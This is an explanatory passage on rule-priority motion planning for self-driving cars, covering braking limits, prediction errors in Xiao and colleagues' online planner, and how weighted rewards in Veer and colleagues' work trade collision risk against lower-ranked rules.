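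A rule that becomes active late can create a conflict that the car could have avoided. A car that brakes at 3.5 m/s², the limit in the nuTonomy example, can stop within 20 metres only if it is travelling below about 12 m/s (43 km/h). Above that speed, a pedestrian standing in the lane comes into range too late for the car to stop, so it has to break a lower rule, such as lane keeping, to protect the top one. Driving more slowly would have kept both rules, but the ranking only determines which rule to break once they conflict.

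Prediction errors grow with time. If a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s stops, a prediction based on current movement is wrong by 15 centimetres after a tenth of a second and by 15 metres after ten seconds. Xiao and colleagues therefore carry out only the first step of each plan before planning again. In the scene with one parked car, their online planner stopped behind the car, whereas the offline planner had driven past it. After the researchers moved the parked car slightly to let the online planner through, it scored 0.622 on minimum speed, compared with 0.539 offline. The tracking step alone took one to two seconds to compute, which is too slow for traffic, although Xiao and colleagues expect a better solver to cut this considerably.

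Veer and colleagues assume that the planner has a correct prediction of how everybody will move, and leave uncertain predictions to future work. Averaging the reward over several predictions would break the priority order. With three rules, keeping the collision rule adds 8.12 to the reward and keeping the second rule adds 4.04. Ignoring the margins, a planner that maximises the average would accept a collision risk of up to 50% to keep the second rule, and up to 25% to keep the third. A base of a = 1,000 would lower the 50% limit to 0.1%. As with any weighted sum, the designer has to decide how much risk of breaking a higher rule is acceptable to keep a lower one.
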